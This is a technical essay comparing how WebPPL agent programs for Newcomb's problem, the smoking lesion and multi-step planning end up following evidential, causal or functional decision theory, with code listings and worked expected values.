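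The predictor in `separate` is right only half the time, so `separate` is a poor description of Newcomb's predictor, but it gives the right numbers for a causal agent. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) points out that a forecast can depend on the choice probabilistically without depending on it causally, and that CDT values an action using the forecast's unconditional probability. A causal agent can therefore know that the predictor is good and still leave the correlation out of this calculation. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) says it is generally accepted that a naive formalisation which ignores the correlation gives the wrong answer, but two-boxers don't accept this.

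### Evidence or an extra cause?

Either evidential or causal reasoning could explain the one-boxing under `copied`. The line `noisyCopy(candidate)` gives the probability of each forecast conditional on the choice, which is what EDT needs, without specifying that the choice causes the forecast. But we can also read the line as a mechanism that takes in a choice and outputs a forecast. The agent would then be reasoning causally, and would one-box because taking one box causes the opaque box to be filled in its world model.

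A standard way of representing causes supports the causal reading. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) writes a causal model as a list of assignments, in which the variables on the right-hand side cause the variable on the left. Unlike an ordinary equation, an assignment is not symmetric. If we intervene on the action in `copied`, the constant that replaces it enters the line that produces the forecast, and the forecast changes. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing in this model. But the model's arrow from the action to the forecast contradicts the story, in which the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses.

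Sjölander also distinguishes the decision theory an agent follows from its subjective model of the world. In those terms, our program's behavior is consistent with either an evidential agent with accurate beliefs or a causal agent with a false belief about what its choice affects.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a model much like `copied` for their evidential agent. In their diagram, an arrow runs from the act to the agent's predisposition, which determines the forecast, apart from errors. They warn that the arrow from the act represents a correlation rather than a cause. Their causal agent has the same probabilities plus a separate causal graph, in which the arrow runs from the predisposition to the act. A WebPPL program has only one structure for both probabilities and causal relations. Some of its lines use the results of others, but the language has no way to mark which of those dependencies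 are causal.

The probabilities can't settle the question either, because the same numbers fit stories with different causes. Neal describes an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everybody. With our accuracy, a participant knows that either 90% or 10% of people take one box, and considers the two equally likely. The predictor has found out which is true, and fills every opaque box if most people are one-boxers. A participant who sees themselves as typical should treat their own choice as evidence about the majority. If they take one box, the probability that it is full is

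0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

By the same calculation, the box is empty with probability 0.9 if they take both. These are the same probabilities as in `copied`, so EDT recommends one-boxing. But everyone gets the same opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with 1 more than one-boxers, and the usual argument that one-boxers end up richer fails. Neal takes both boxes in this problem and presents it as a step toward taking both in the standard problem.

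Seeing how a programmer models other problems helps to decide which reading fits their program. In the smoking lesion problem, the same approach would draw the lesion from the candidate action, with `flip(candidate ? 0.8 : 0.2)`. Smoking doesn't cause the lesion, so this line can only represent smoking as evidence of it, and the agent almost always abstains. Another programmer might refuse to write that line but keep `noisyCopy(candidate)` for Newcomb's problem. That programmer must think that forecasts depend on choices in some way that lesions don't. Functional decision theory, discussed below, takes this position.

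### Order in the code and order in the story

Here are two ways to generate an action and a forecast that agree 90% of the time:

```
// forecast from action
var action = uniformDraw(choices);
var forecast = noisyCopy(action);

// action from forecast
var forecast = uniformDraw(choices);
var action = noisyCopy(forecast);
```

Both listings give probability 0.45 to each pair in which the action and prediction agree, and 0.05 to each pair in which they disagree. If the expectation query generates a pair and keeps only the runs in which the action equals the candidate, it returns 9 and 2 for either listing, because conditioning uses only the joint probabilities.

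Argument passing puts the candidate action in place of the line that draws the action, which gives different results for the two listings. If the forecast comes from the action, it follows the candidate, and the values are 9 and 2. If the action comes from the forecast, this removes the only link between them, so the forecast stays at even odds and the values are 5 and 6.

An evidential programmer can draw the action and the forecast in either order, but a causal programmer who passes the action as an argument must not draw the forecast from it. Drawing the action from the forecast doesn't quite match the story either, because the forecast doesn't cause the choice, and both come from the agent's character. But this inaccuracy is harmless, since replacing the line that draws the action removes its link to the forecast, whether the action was drawn from the forecast or from the character.

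The order that causes trouble is often the easier one to program. A world model is usually a function that takes an action and returns what follows, like the `transition` function in the restaurant program. The natural way to add something correlated with the action to such a function is to compute it from the action. Effects of the action and things merely correlated with it then look the same in the code.

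In the notation of Di Lavore and colleagues, two neighbouring statements can swap places without changing the program's meaning if neither uses the other's output. So even if a program draws the forecast before the action, the forecast may not be causally prior, and the two may not even be related.

### Forcing the forecast to match

A program can also correlate the forecast and the action by drawing them separately and discarding runs in which they disagree. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) models Newcomb's problem this way.

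They use a calculus of diagrams, in which boxes stand for random processes and wires carry values between them. In the existing version, based on Markov categories, a diagram can copy or discard a value but can't check whether two values are equal. In a shorter version of the paper, Di Lavore and Román explain that such a check would take two inputs and return nothing, and the only process of that type in a Markov category ignores its inputs. They therefore add a comparator, which passes on a value if its two inputs are equal and fails otherwise. Failed runs leave the total probability below 1, so a final step rescales what remains.

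One program for Newcomb's problem draws an action and a forecast with separate fair coin flips, so each of the four combinations has probability one quarter. It then conditions on the two being equal, which removes the combinations where the predictor is wrong. To evaluate an action, it also conditions on the agent taking that action, which leaves a single combination. With payoffs of 100 for the opaque box and 1 for the clear one, one-boxing gives 100 and two-boxing gives 1, so the program recommends one-boxing.

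Di Lavore and Román's formula for EDT conditions on the action and averages the utility, which matches the definition used here. However, they describe EDT as prescribing the action we observe ourselves to have taken in the best possible outcome, which sounds like conditioning on a good outcome and inferring the action, as the one-level agent does. The two procedures can disagree when the predictor makes mistakes. The best possible outcome is then 11, which only a two-boxer can get, so an agent that conditioned on it would always take both boxes.

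Di Lavore and Román reach the unusual conclusion that EDT still recommends one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares find that it recommends two-boxing, because an agent that sees a full box does better by taking both. Di Lavore and Román's rule conditions only on the action, while Yudkowsky and Soares also condition on what the agent has seen. If we pass the visible forecast into our expectation query, one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing 11 when the box is full, and 0 and 1 when it is empty. The agent two-boxes 73% of the time in both cases.

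Di Lavore and Román leave a full comparison with CDT to later work. A comparator treats its two inputs alike, so the constraint doesn't show whether the action influences the forecast or the other way around. A causal version would need that information.

The constraint can be loosened for a fallible predictor. Di Lavore and colleagues do this for an 80% accurate predictor, with the same payoffs of 10 and 1. They draw a third variable that is true with probability 4/5 if the action and forecast agree and 1/5 if they don't, and then observe that it is true. One-boxing is worth 8 and two-boxing 3. A 90% version for our agent is

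```
var matched = function(candidate) {
  var forecast = uniformDraw(choices);
  condition(noisyCopy(candidate) === forecast);
  return forecast;
};
```

The agent calls this function inside its expectation query, so `condition` applies to each candidate action separately. The forecast is equally likely to be either action before conditioning, and matches the candidate action with probability 0.9 afterwards. The expected values are 9 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes 99.9% of the time, as with `copied`.

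Forcing a match and drawing a copy are equivalent only because the forecast starts at even odds. Suppose the line inside `matched` forecast one-boxing just 10% of the time. Because that forecast would be rare, the probability that the box is full given one-boxing would drop from 0.9 to 0.5. One-boxing would still be worth 5, against about 1.1 for two-boxing. But if the starting probability fell below about 1.2%, even an evidential agent would two-box. This can't happen with `copied`, because the programmer sets the conditional accuracy directly.

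### Which query contains the constraint

We can move the constraint from the expectation query into the agent's query:

```
Infer({model() {
  var candidate = uniformDraw(choices);
  var forecast = uniformDraw(choices);
  condition(noisyCopy(candidate) === forecast);
  var eu = expectation(Infer({model() {
    var newForecast = uniformDraw(choices);
    return payoff(candidate, newForecast);
  }}));
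  factor(eu);
  return candidate;
}});
```

This program contains an accurate predictor, but the agent two-boxes 73% of the time. The condition discards half the runs with each candidate action, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged. The expectation query then draws a new forecast, independent of the candidate action, and uses it to compute expected payoffs of 5 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing.

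This mistake would be easy to make in a longer program. A programmer could state the predictor's accuracy once, at the top of the agent's query, and then call a world model that makes its own forecast. The constraint would be right, but it would apply to a variable that never affects the payoff.

A constraint in the agent's query can still influence the choice if the forecast doesn't start at even odds. Suppose both forecasts in this program predict one-boxing 80% of the time. The constraint then keeps 74% of the one-boxing runs and 26% of the two-boxing runs. The expectation query returns 8 for one-boxing and 9 for two-boxing, which is the causal ranking, but the agent one-boxes 51% of the time. The constraint acts like an uneven prior over actions, favouring the choice predicted more often.

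If the programmer deletes `newForecast` and computes the payoff from the outer `forecast`, each run contains one action, one forecast and one payoff. The expectation query then has nothing to average, and the program becomes a one-level agent. At even odds, it one-boxes 77% of the time.

### When does the one-level agent take one box?

If the one-level agent draws the forecast separately, it two-boxes 73% of the time, like the two-level agent, because two-boxing adds 1 to utility whatever the forecast is.

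If the program draws the forecast from the action, or forces a match from even odds, the predictor's accuracy matters. Call it *r*. The weights, leaving out the equal action priors, are

- One-boxing: *r* · *e*¹⁰ + (1 − *r*) · *e*⁰
- Two-boxing: (1 − *r*) · *e*¹¹ + *r* · *e*¹

At *r* = 0.9, these are about 19,824 and 5,990, which gives the 77% above. To find the accuracy at which the agent is indifferent, we set the two weights equal and solve for *r*:

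*r* = (*e*¹¹ − 1) / ((*e* + 1)(*e*¹⁰ − 1)) ≈ 0.731

EDT's threshold is only 0.55, from the earlier calculation. When the predictor's accuracy is between 0.55 and 0.73, EDT recommends one box, but the one-level agent favours two.

The one-level agent needs a better predictor than EDT does to favour one-boxing, because runs with an empty box have almost no weight. If we ignore those runs, one-boxing has weight *r* · *e*¹⁰ and two-boxing has weight (1 − *r*) · *e*¹¹, so the agent favours one-boxing when *r*/(1 − *r*) is greater than *e*. The size of the opaque box's prize cancels out, leaving only the odds of a correct prediction and the value of the clear box. If the opaque box could hold 1,000 instead of 10, EDT's threshold would fall to 0.5005, while the one-level threshold would stay at 0.73.

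The one-level threshold also depends on alpha. It approaches EDT's threshold as alpha approaches zero, and is about 0.95 at alpha = 3. Our 90% accurate predictor is accurate enough for the agent to favour one box only while alpha is below log 9, or about 2.2. Above that, the agent favours taking both boxes, as CDT does, but only because it expects the predictor to be wrong in its favour. Its weighted runs increasingly consist of the case where the predictor makes a mistake and the agent gets 11.

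### A predictor that runs the agent's program

So far, the programmer has supplied the predictor's accuracy as a number. A predictor could instead forecast by running the agent's own code. This requires a recursion limit, because an agent that models such a predictor must also model the predictor's model of the agent, and so on forever.

```
var predictedAgent = function(depth) {
  return Infer({model() {
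    var candidate = uniformDraw(choices);
    var eu = expectation(Infer({model() {
      var simulated = depth === 0 ? uniformDraw(choices)
                                  : sample(predictedAgent(depth - 1));
      return payoff(candidate, noisyCopy(simulated));
    }}));
    factor(eu);
    return candidate;
  }});
};
```

At depth 0, the predictor guesses, so the agent two-boxes 73% of the time. At depth 1, the predictor runs that agent and forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.32, allowing for misreadings. The values fall to 3.2 for one-boxing and 4.2 for two-boxing, but they still differ by 1, so the agent still two-boxes 73% of the time. Greater depth changes nothing, because the predictor draws its own sample from the agent's program, independently of the candidate action.

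A predictor whose forecast is independent of the agent's choice can still look accurate. If it never misreads its simulation and alpha is 3, the agent and the simulation each two-box 95% of the time, so the forecast is right 91% of the time. But in the rare runs where the agent takes one box, the forecast is right only 5% of the time. Neal requires the predictor in a valid Newcomb problem to be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two, and notes that a high overall success rate doesn't guarantee this. If nearly everyone takes two boxes, a predictor that nearly always predicts two-boxing will have a good record without giving anyone evidence about their own case.

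Simulation can also give a causal agent a reason to one-box. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of a person would require a detailed simulation of their thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, someone who is choosing can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulated one. A simulated participant's choice really does cause the box to be full or empty. We can write this by replacing the contents of the expectation query with

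```
var real = flip(0.5);
var other = uniformDraw(choices);
return real ? payoff(candidate, noisyCopy(other))
            : payoff(other, noisyCopy(candidate));
```

If the agent is real, one-boxing lowers its payoff by 1. If it is the simulation, one-boxing raises the real participant's expected payoff by 8. The average gain is 3.5, so the agent one-boxes 97% of the time. It would favour one-boxing whenever its probability of being the simulation exceeded 1/9. This is ordinary causal reasoning, because the forecast uses the candidate only in the runs where the candidate causes it. Neal must assume that the simulated participant cares about what the real one receives. Without that assumption, two-boxing is still the CDT choice. `predictedAgent` can't reason this way because its expectation query always treats the candidate as the real choice.

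### Replacing the output at every call

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as an alternative to both CDT and EDT, reaches one-boxing without any uncertainty about who is choosing. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may run in more than one place. CDT intervenes on the physical act, so a forecast made earlier stays the same. FDT intervenes on the function's output, so the act and any accurate prediction of it change together. In the notation used for CDT, the agent chooses the *a* that maximises

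E[U | do(output of the agent's decision function = *a*)]

In `predictedAgent`, this means substituting the candidate wherever the code calls the agent. The substitution removes the line that samples a simulated choice, and the forecast becomes `noisyCopy(candidate)`. One-boxing then has a value of 9 and two-boxing a value of 2, so the agent one-boxes 99.9% of the time. The table lists the results for all the programs.

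| How the program produces the forecast | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Probability of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Two-level agent* | | | |
| Separate draw | 5 | 6 | 26.9% |
| Drawn from the candidate | 9 | 2 | 99.9% |
| Forced to match in the expectation query | 9 | 2 | 99.9% |
| Forced to match in the agent's query, then redrawn | 5 | 6 | 26.9% |
| New sample from the agent's program | 3.2 | 4.2 | 26.9% |
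| Agent may be the simulation | 7.25 | 3.75 | 97.1% |
| Candidate substituted at every call | 9 | 2 | 99.9% |
| *One-level agent* | | | |
| Separate draw | – | – | 26.9% |
| Drawn from the candidate or forced to match | – | – | 76.8% |

After the substitution, the code computes the same thing as `copied`, so `copied` has a functional reading as well as an evidential and a causal one. The functional and evidential readings recommend different actions in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion doesn't run the agent's program, so the functional reading has no call to replace. The probability of a lesion then stays the same whichever action the agent considers, and the agent smokes. FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking, whereas EDT recommends one-boxing and abstaining, and CDT recommends two-boxing and smoking.

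One of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments for FDT is that its followers end up with more. In our example, suppose a predictor runs the agent's actual program and misreads the result 10% of the time. An agent that substitutes its candidate at every call gets about 9.0 on average, while one that treats the forecast as a separate draw gets about 3.9.

The substitution is simple to describe in code but harder to justify. A function with fixed inputs has only one output, or one distribution of outputs, so asking what would follow from a different one means reasoning about a mathematical impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. Even our small program requires a judgment from the programmer, because `predictedAgent(2)` calls `predictedAgent(1)`, which is strictly a different computation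 since its input differs. The agent one-boxes only if the programmer treats the recursion limit as a technical detail and counts both calls as the same decision.

A predictor may also reach its forecast without calling the agent's function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators that differ in design but give the same answer to the same sum. Replacing calls wouldn't capture that connection, because the two devices share no code. Their formula instead takes as input a graph of everything that depends on the function's output. They describe how to construct such a graph as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

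Neal raises a related difficulty, using a predictor that could exist today. It sorts people into categories using ordinary facts, such as church membership, library loans or bowling scores, and predicts that each person will choose what most people in their category have chosen before. It might be right 80% of the time, well above EDT's threshold, without any model of how a particular person thinks. Neal observes that the case for one-boxing under FDT appears to assume that the predictor has an accurate model of the agent. A program for the category-based predictor would contain no call to the agent's decision function, so replacing calls to that function would not change the forecast. If both forecasts were equally likely, one-boxing would have a value of 5 and two-boxing a value of 6, and the agent would two-box 73% of the time.

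## Which theory does the program follow when it plans several steps ahead?

A program that plans several steps ahead treats its current choice causally because, like the one-step agents, it passes the action as an argument. Planning also raises the question of whether the agent should treat its own past actions as evidence about the world. The published planners don't, but CDT doesn't settle whether they should, and adding a line of code that does this can change the agent's next decision.

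### How the planner values an action

Tom's problem ends with one meal. In a longer problem, the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the program needs some way to predict its own later choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, let the agent's query and the calculation of expected utility call each other. Without their discounting of later rewards, the program looks roughly like this:

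```
var planner = function(state) {
  return Infer({model() {
    var candidate = uniformDraw(actions);
    factor(alpha * value(state, candidate));
    return candidate;
  }});
};

var value = function(state, action) {
  return isFinal(state) ? 0 :
    utility(state, action) + expectation(Infer({model() {
      var next = transition(state, action);
      var later = sample(planner(next));
      return value(next, later);
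    }}));
};
```

The planner draws a candidate and hands it to `value` along with the current state. `value` adds up the immediate utility and the expected utility of everything that follows. To find the second part, it simulates the next state, runs the whole planner again from there, samples the action that the planner would take, and values that action in the same way. The recursion stops at a final state. In symbols, with *s*′ for the next state and *a*′ for the next action,

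EU(*s*, *a*) = U(*s*, *a*) + E[EU(*s*′, *a*′)]

The program therefore takes the current action as an argument but predicts each later action by sampling from its own code.

A small example in StampyAI's copy of the book shows what the prediction does. An agent starts at 0 on a line of integers and has four moves, each one step left, one step right or no step. Before each move, it collects the utility of the point it occupies. Point 3 has a utility of 1 and every other point has 0, so the agent must go right on its first three moves to collect anything. With alpha set to 100, as in the book, it goes right all three times in almost every run.

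At alpha = 1, the agent expects to make mistakes. It predicts going right from 1 with probability 0.47 and from 2 with probability 0.58, so the first step right is worth only 0.47 × 0.58, or 0.27. The agent takes that step 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

The program can also mispredict its own later choices. Evans and colleagues model people who overvalue rewards close at hand. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, which passes a donut shop, and gives in to temptation when she gets near the shop. Her program missed this because it predicted her later choices from her preferences at the start. Beth has similar preferences, but her program predicts the temptation correctly, so she takes a longer route.

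None of this makes the planner evidential, because it samples its later actions but never conditions on them, so they give it no evidence about the present. If the agent can see the whole state, its current action can't be evidence of a hidden state either, so the causal and evidential values agree, as they did for Tom.

### What the planner learns when the state is hidden

If the agent can't see the state, the program replaces it with a belief, which is a distribution over states. After each action, the program updates the belief:

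```
var updateBelief = function(belief, pastAction, seen) {
  return Infer({model() {
    var state = sample(belief);
    var next = transition(state, pastAction);
    condition(look(next) === seen);
    return next;
  }});
};
```

The function `look` returns what the agent would see in a given state. The condition keeps the runs in which this matches what the agent actually saw. The past action goes into `transition` as an argument, and no line asks how likely the agent was to take it. If *b* is the old belief and *o* the observation, the new belief is

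*b*′(*s*′) ∝ P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) · Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*)

The action can change the belief only through its consequences. A simplified planner elsewhere in the book illustrates this. It assumes that after a certain point it will stop learning from observations and will update only on its own actions. On a grid where moves always succeed, such an agent would keep track of its location but learn nothing more about anything hidden.

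To treat the past action as evidence too, we can add a line after the state is sampled:

```
observe(selfModel(state), pastAction);
```

Here `selfModel` returns the distribution of the agent's actions in each state. The line multiplies each term in the sum by P(*a* | *s*), so the belief shifts toward states in which the agent would probably have acted as it did.

### Three sequential theories

Everitt and colleagues extend CDT and EDT to agents that act repeatedly. Let *h* be the history of actions and percepts so far, where a percept is whatever the agent observes and receives after acting. Let *e* be the next percept, *u*(*e*) its utility, and π the agent's policy for the remaining steps. All three of their theories value an action by the same recursion,

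V(*h*, *a*) = Σₑ P(*e* | …) · (*u*(*e*) + V(*h a e*, next action under π))

and fill the gap differently:

- Sequential causal decision theory uses P(*e* | *h*, do(*a*)).
- Action-evidential decision theory uses P(*e* | *h*, *a*).
- Policy-evidential decision theory uses P(*e* | *h*, *a*, π), so it also treats the agent's planned later actions as evidence.

Causal decision theory has only one version for planning several steps ahead, because intervening on later actions gives no information about the next percept. Everitt and colleagues prove that the next percept has the same probability whether the intervention sets the whole policy or only the next action.

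Their example of a parasite and a kitten distinguishes all three theories. Half of agents have a parasite that will cost them 10. An agent can pay 4 for a doctor, who removes it. Among agents who don't go to the doctor, an infected agent falls ill immediately with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten first, while a healthy agent always meets one. Petting the kitten is worth 1. Infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2. Infected and healthy agents are equally likely to go to the doctor, so that choice isn't evidence about whether an agent has the parasite.

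| Theory | Value of skipping the doctor | Value of going | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | −4.40 | −4 | Go; would pet a kitten |
| Action-evidential | −4.29 | −4 | Go; would not pet |
| Policy-evidential | −3.55 | −4 | Skip; would not pet |

The causal agent would pet the kitten because petting can't infect it. The action-evidential agent wouldn't, but it doesn't use that fact until it has a kitten in front of it. The policy-evidential agent immediately infers from the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten that it is probably healthy, so it saves the doctor's fee.

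The policy-evidential result depends on an odd detail of the calculation. If the agent falls ill before meeting a kitten, its second action does nothing, but the model still gives that action only a 50% chance of matching the policy. Conditioning on the policy therefore halves the weight of the runs in which the agent falls ill early. If that action always matched, skipping the doctor would be worth −5.12, and the policy-evidential agent would go to the doctor too. The reasoning in the story does work if the model fixes in advance whether the agent would pet a kitten. Knowing that it wouldn't then lowers the probability of infection to 0.2, and skipping the doctor is worth −2.

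The recursive program follows the causal theory here. If it skips the doctor and meets a kitten, the probability it assigns to having the parasite falls from 1/2 to 1/6, because healthy agents meet kittens more often. It then pets the kitten 73% of the time at alpha = 1. Allowing for the noise in its own choices, it values skipping the doctor at −4.56 and goes to the doctor 64% of the time.

Like a causal agent, the program will also pay to bind its later self. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent facing Newcomb's problem for a million dollars can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If it signs before the prediction, the predictor will expect it to take one box. A planner that predicts it would take both boxes without the contract values signing at $700,000 and refusing at $501,000, so it signs. Both evidential agents refuse, because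 they expect to take one box anyway.

However, the program and the causal theory handle the past differently. Everitt and colleagues treat past actions as evidence about the hidden state in all three theories. Their causal agent intervenes on the action it is considering and conditions on *h*, which includes its past actions. The recursive program never conditions on its own actions. This difference doesn't show up in the doctor example, because the first action gives no evidence about the hidden state.

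### Smoking, then treatment

The difference appears when the agent makes a second decision after smoking. Suppose the lesion is the same as before, with a smoking rate of 0.8 among people who have it and 0.2 among those who don't, but its loss of 10 comes at the second step. Before that loss occurs, an agent that has smoked can pay 6 for a treatment that prevents it. People buy the treatment equally often with and without the lesion, so buying it isn't evidence of having the lesion.

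Suppose the agent has just smoked. If its past action is only an input, the belief update leaves the probability of a lesion at 0.5. The treatment saves 5 on average and costs 6, so it isn't worth buying. At alpha = 1, the agent buys it 27% of the time.

If the past action also counts as evidence, the probability rises to 0.8, as it did for the earlier agent with a self-model. The treatment now saves 8 on average, and the agent buys it 88% of the time.

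Both agents reason causally about the treatment decision, since each passes the candidate action to its world model as an argument. They differ only in what they believe when they make that decision. The program evaluates options in the expectation query and records what has happened in the belief update, and the language does not require the two to treat actions the same way. A programmer can therefore write an agent that reasons causally about its present action and evidentially about its past ones without noticing that these were separate choices.

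The combination causes trouble when the agent plans ahead. The table shows how strict maximisers value the first choice.

| How the agent treats its smoking | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining | If it smokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an input throughout (the recursive program) | −4 | −5 | Declines treatment |
| By Everitt and colleagues' causal theory | −5 | −2 | Buys treatment |
| By either of their evidential theories | −5 | −2 | Buys treatment |
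| As an input while planning, as evidence afterwards | −5 | −5 | Buys treatment |

The causal theory recommends abstaining, even though smoking doesn't cause the lesion. The formula intervenes on smoking at the first step, but the penalty arrives at the second. By then smoking is part of the history, and the formula conditions on the history even when the agent is only imagining it. Abstaining looks good because the agent imagines a later self that has abstained and so believes it is probably healthy.

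If the same cost arrived immediately, with no treatment available, this theory would recommend smoking, as CDT did in the one-step problem. Delaying the cost by one step shouldn't reverse a causal recommendation, so the reversal seems to be a flaw in the extension rather than a consequence of CDT.

The agent in the last row of the table avoids the flaw. It keeps the probability of the lesion at 0.5 while it compares smoking with abstaining, and correctly predicts that after smoking it will change its mind and buy the treatment. It therefore expects to spend 6 on a treatment it now values at 5. Before smoking, it would pay up to 1 to make the treatment unavailable, much as Beth goes out of her way to avoid the donut shop.

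### Should an agent learn from its own past actions?

*Shaking the foundations* (2021), a paper on models that predict sequences and also act, argues that a model's own actions are interventions, so the model can learn from their effects but not from the actions themselves. In its example, one box holds a prize and another a frog, and a model has learned from someone who knew where the prize was and always opened that box. If the model opens a box at random and conditions on its own pick, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although the chance is one half. The paper calls such mistakes delusions, and they come from the factor P(*a* | *s*) that our extra line adds.

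*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) bases a method of control on the same principle. Its agent is uncertain which of several models of the world is right. It updates each model's probability by multiplying in the likelihood of each observation given the preceding action, and it leaves out the likelihoods of the actions themselves. The WebPPL belief update does the same.

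*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) notes that engineers can use almost every method of adaptive control successfully without considering causality. But in these methods, the programmer specifies the probability of an observation given an action and gives the action no probability of its own, which already treats the action as an intervention, whether or not the programmer calls it one.

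Everitt and colleagues have a good reason to let an agent treat its past actions as evidence about a hidden state, since that state may have influenced them. An agent that remembers smoking has learned a fact about the world, and it would be strange to ignore it. CDT allows this update because CDT is a rule for comparing present options, and the past choice to smoke is no longer one of them.

The right answer depends on what produced the action. A comment under *the bayesian agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives a belief update from the premise that an agent can't act on information it hasn't seen. Under that premise, the agent's action is independent of the hidden state given everything it has observed, so the two updates agree, as EDT and CDT did for an independent draw.

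The recursive program meets this condition because its code chooses based on a belief and never checks for the lesion itself. If 100 such planners smoke, about 50 have the lesion, so treating them all costs 600 and saves 500. Among 100 smokers from the population in the story, about 80 have the lesion, so treating them all saves 800 for the same cost. A planner that uses the population's smoking rates in its self-model will therefore buy the treatment even though, for planners like it, the treatment costs more than it saves on average.

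*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes the same error in models trained on other people's behaviour, where the model infers a hidden state from an action that is independent of it. Further training on the correct distribution removes the error. The paper still recommends training on other people's behaviour first, because the model can learn the rules of the task from that plentiful data and then correct the error with little further training. For the planner, the equivalent correction is to estimate `selfModel` from its own record.

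*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains that a model should update differently on an action it produced than on one produced by a third party whose policy it doesn't know. WebPPL programs can apply both rules to the same action. The planner takes smoking as an input, while an observer's query that tries to infer the planner's preferences conditions on it. Evans and colleagues use this kind of query to learn what people value from the routes they take.

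An agent that sometimes fails to do what it chose needs to apply both rules to its own behaviour. In the earlier example of slips, 20% of choices to abstain end in smoking if the agent has the lesion, and 20% of choices to smoke end in abstaining if it doesn't. Suppose the agent remembers its choice. If it chose to smoke and did, the probability of a lesion rises only to 1/1.8, or 0.56, and the treatment still isn't worth 6. If it chose to abstain and finds it has smoked, it certainly has the lesion and should buy the treatment. The belief update should therefore take the choice as an input and condition on the act, because the act is an effect of the choice.

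## Is the independent draw a decision theory or an assumption about the agent?

When a program draws its candidate action with `uniformDraw`, EDT and CDT assign the action the same value, so the code alone doesn't show whether the draw reflects a decision theory or an assumption about the agent. The program could describe an evidential agent that thinks nothing in the world model causes its action, or a causal agent that knows its action has causes and ignores them. These agents make the same choice in most problems, but they can choose differently when they have evidence about something their action affects.

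### One formula for both theories

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that the dispute between causal and evidential theorists is really about what an agent should condition on. It could be an act, such as smoking, or a separate event that brings the act about. That event is an intervention if it causes the act and nothing else in the model causes it. The argument has three premises:

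1. An agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it.
2. A choice is an intervention, so nothing in the model causes it.
3. Anything without causes in the model is probabilistically independent of everything it doesn't affect.

A choice therefore gives no evidence about a hidden lesion or an earlier prediction, so the agent smokes and takes both boxes, as CDT recommends. Premise 1 is EDT's own rule. Premise 3 comes from the causal Markov condition, the causal modelling axiom that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it doesn't affect. Only premise 2 is left to dispute, and someone who rejects it conditions on the act itself and gets EDT's usual recommendations. The difference depends on whether an intervention occurs when someone decides. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, quotes Glymour and Meek's conclusion that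 it "does not turn on any difference in normative principles".

`uniformDraw` satisfies premise 2 because its only input is a list of options. An expectation query that conditions on the draw applies premise 1, and the cancellation of P(*a*) in the earlier proof serves as premise 3. On this reading, the default program implements evidential decision theory for an agent that believes its act has no causes in the model.

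We can ask how sure of this the agent has to be. In the following expectation query for Newcomb's problem, the action is free of causes with probability `q` and otherwise follows the forecast 90% of the time:

```
var forecast = uniformDraw(choices);
var free = flip(q);
var action = free ? uniformDraw(choices) : noisyCopy(forecast);
condition(action === candidate);
return payoff(candidate, forecast);
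```

If the agent assigns probability *q* to its choice being uncaused, the forecast matches the action with probability 0.5*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*), or 0.9 − 0.4*q*. One-boxing has the higher evidential value when this probability exceeds 0.55, so the agent favours two boxes only if *q* is above 0.875. An agent that is 80% sure its choice is uncaused, for example, should still take one box.

Hardly anyone facing a reliable predictor could be that sure they are intervening. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern grants this but offers two-boxers a reply. On this reply, people in Newcomb's problem should be confident that they are not intervening, and therefore that they are not making a genuine choice. But standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, so they should ignore the possibilities in which they aren't intervening. In the program, this means adding `condition(free)`, which gives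 the causal values of 5 and 6 for any nonzero `q`, however small.

With that line, the agent now believes that its act probably has a cause, but it evaluates its options as if they were uncaused. That is much closer to following a decision theory than to holding a belief about itself.

### The draw as causal theory

A causal theorist could arrive at the default program by starting from a model in which the act has causes, removing the line that generates the act, and supplying the act from outside. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) describes this procedure for an agent's own decision model. Spohn worked out a version of it in the 1970s and considers it very close to Glymour and Meek's approach.

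On this reading, the programmer uses `uniformDraw` in place of the act's causes. The programmer is treating those causes as irrelevant to the decision, which is CDT, but isn't asserting that the act has no causes.

The presence or absence of `condition` doesn't decide between the readings. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that we can regard the probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. In Glymour and Meek's full framework, however, the intervention variable also has a value for "no intervention". If the agent is certain of that value and treats interventions as merely hypothetical, it conditions on events of probability zero, which Stern considers a departure from EDT. `uniformDraw` avoids this by giving every option a positive probability, but the model then can't represent the possibility that the agent isn't intervening.

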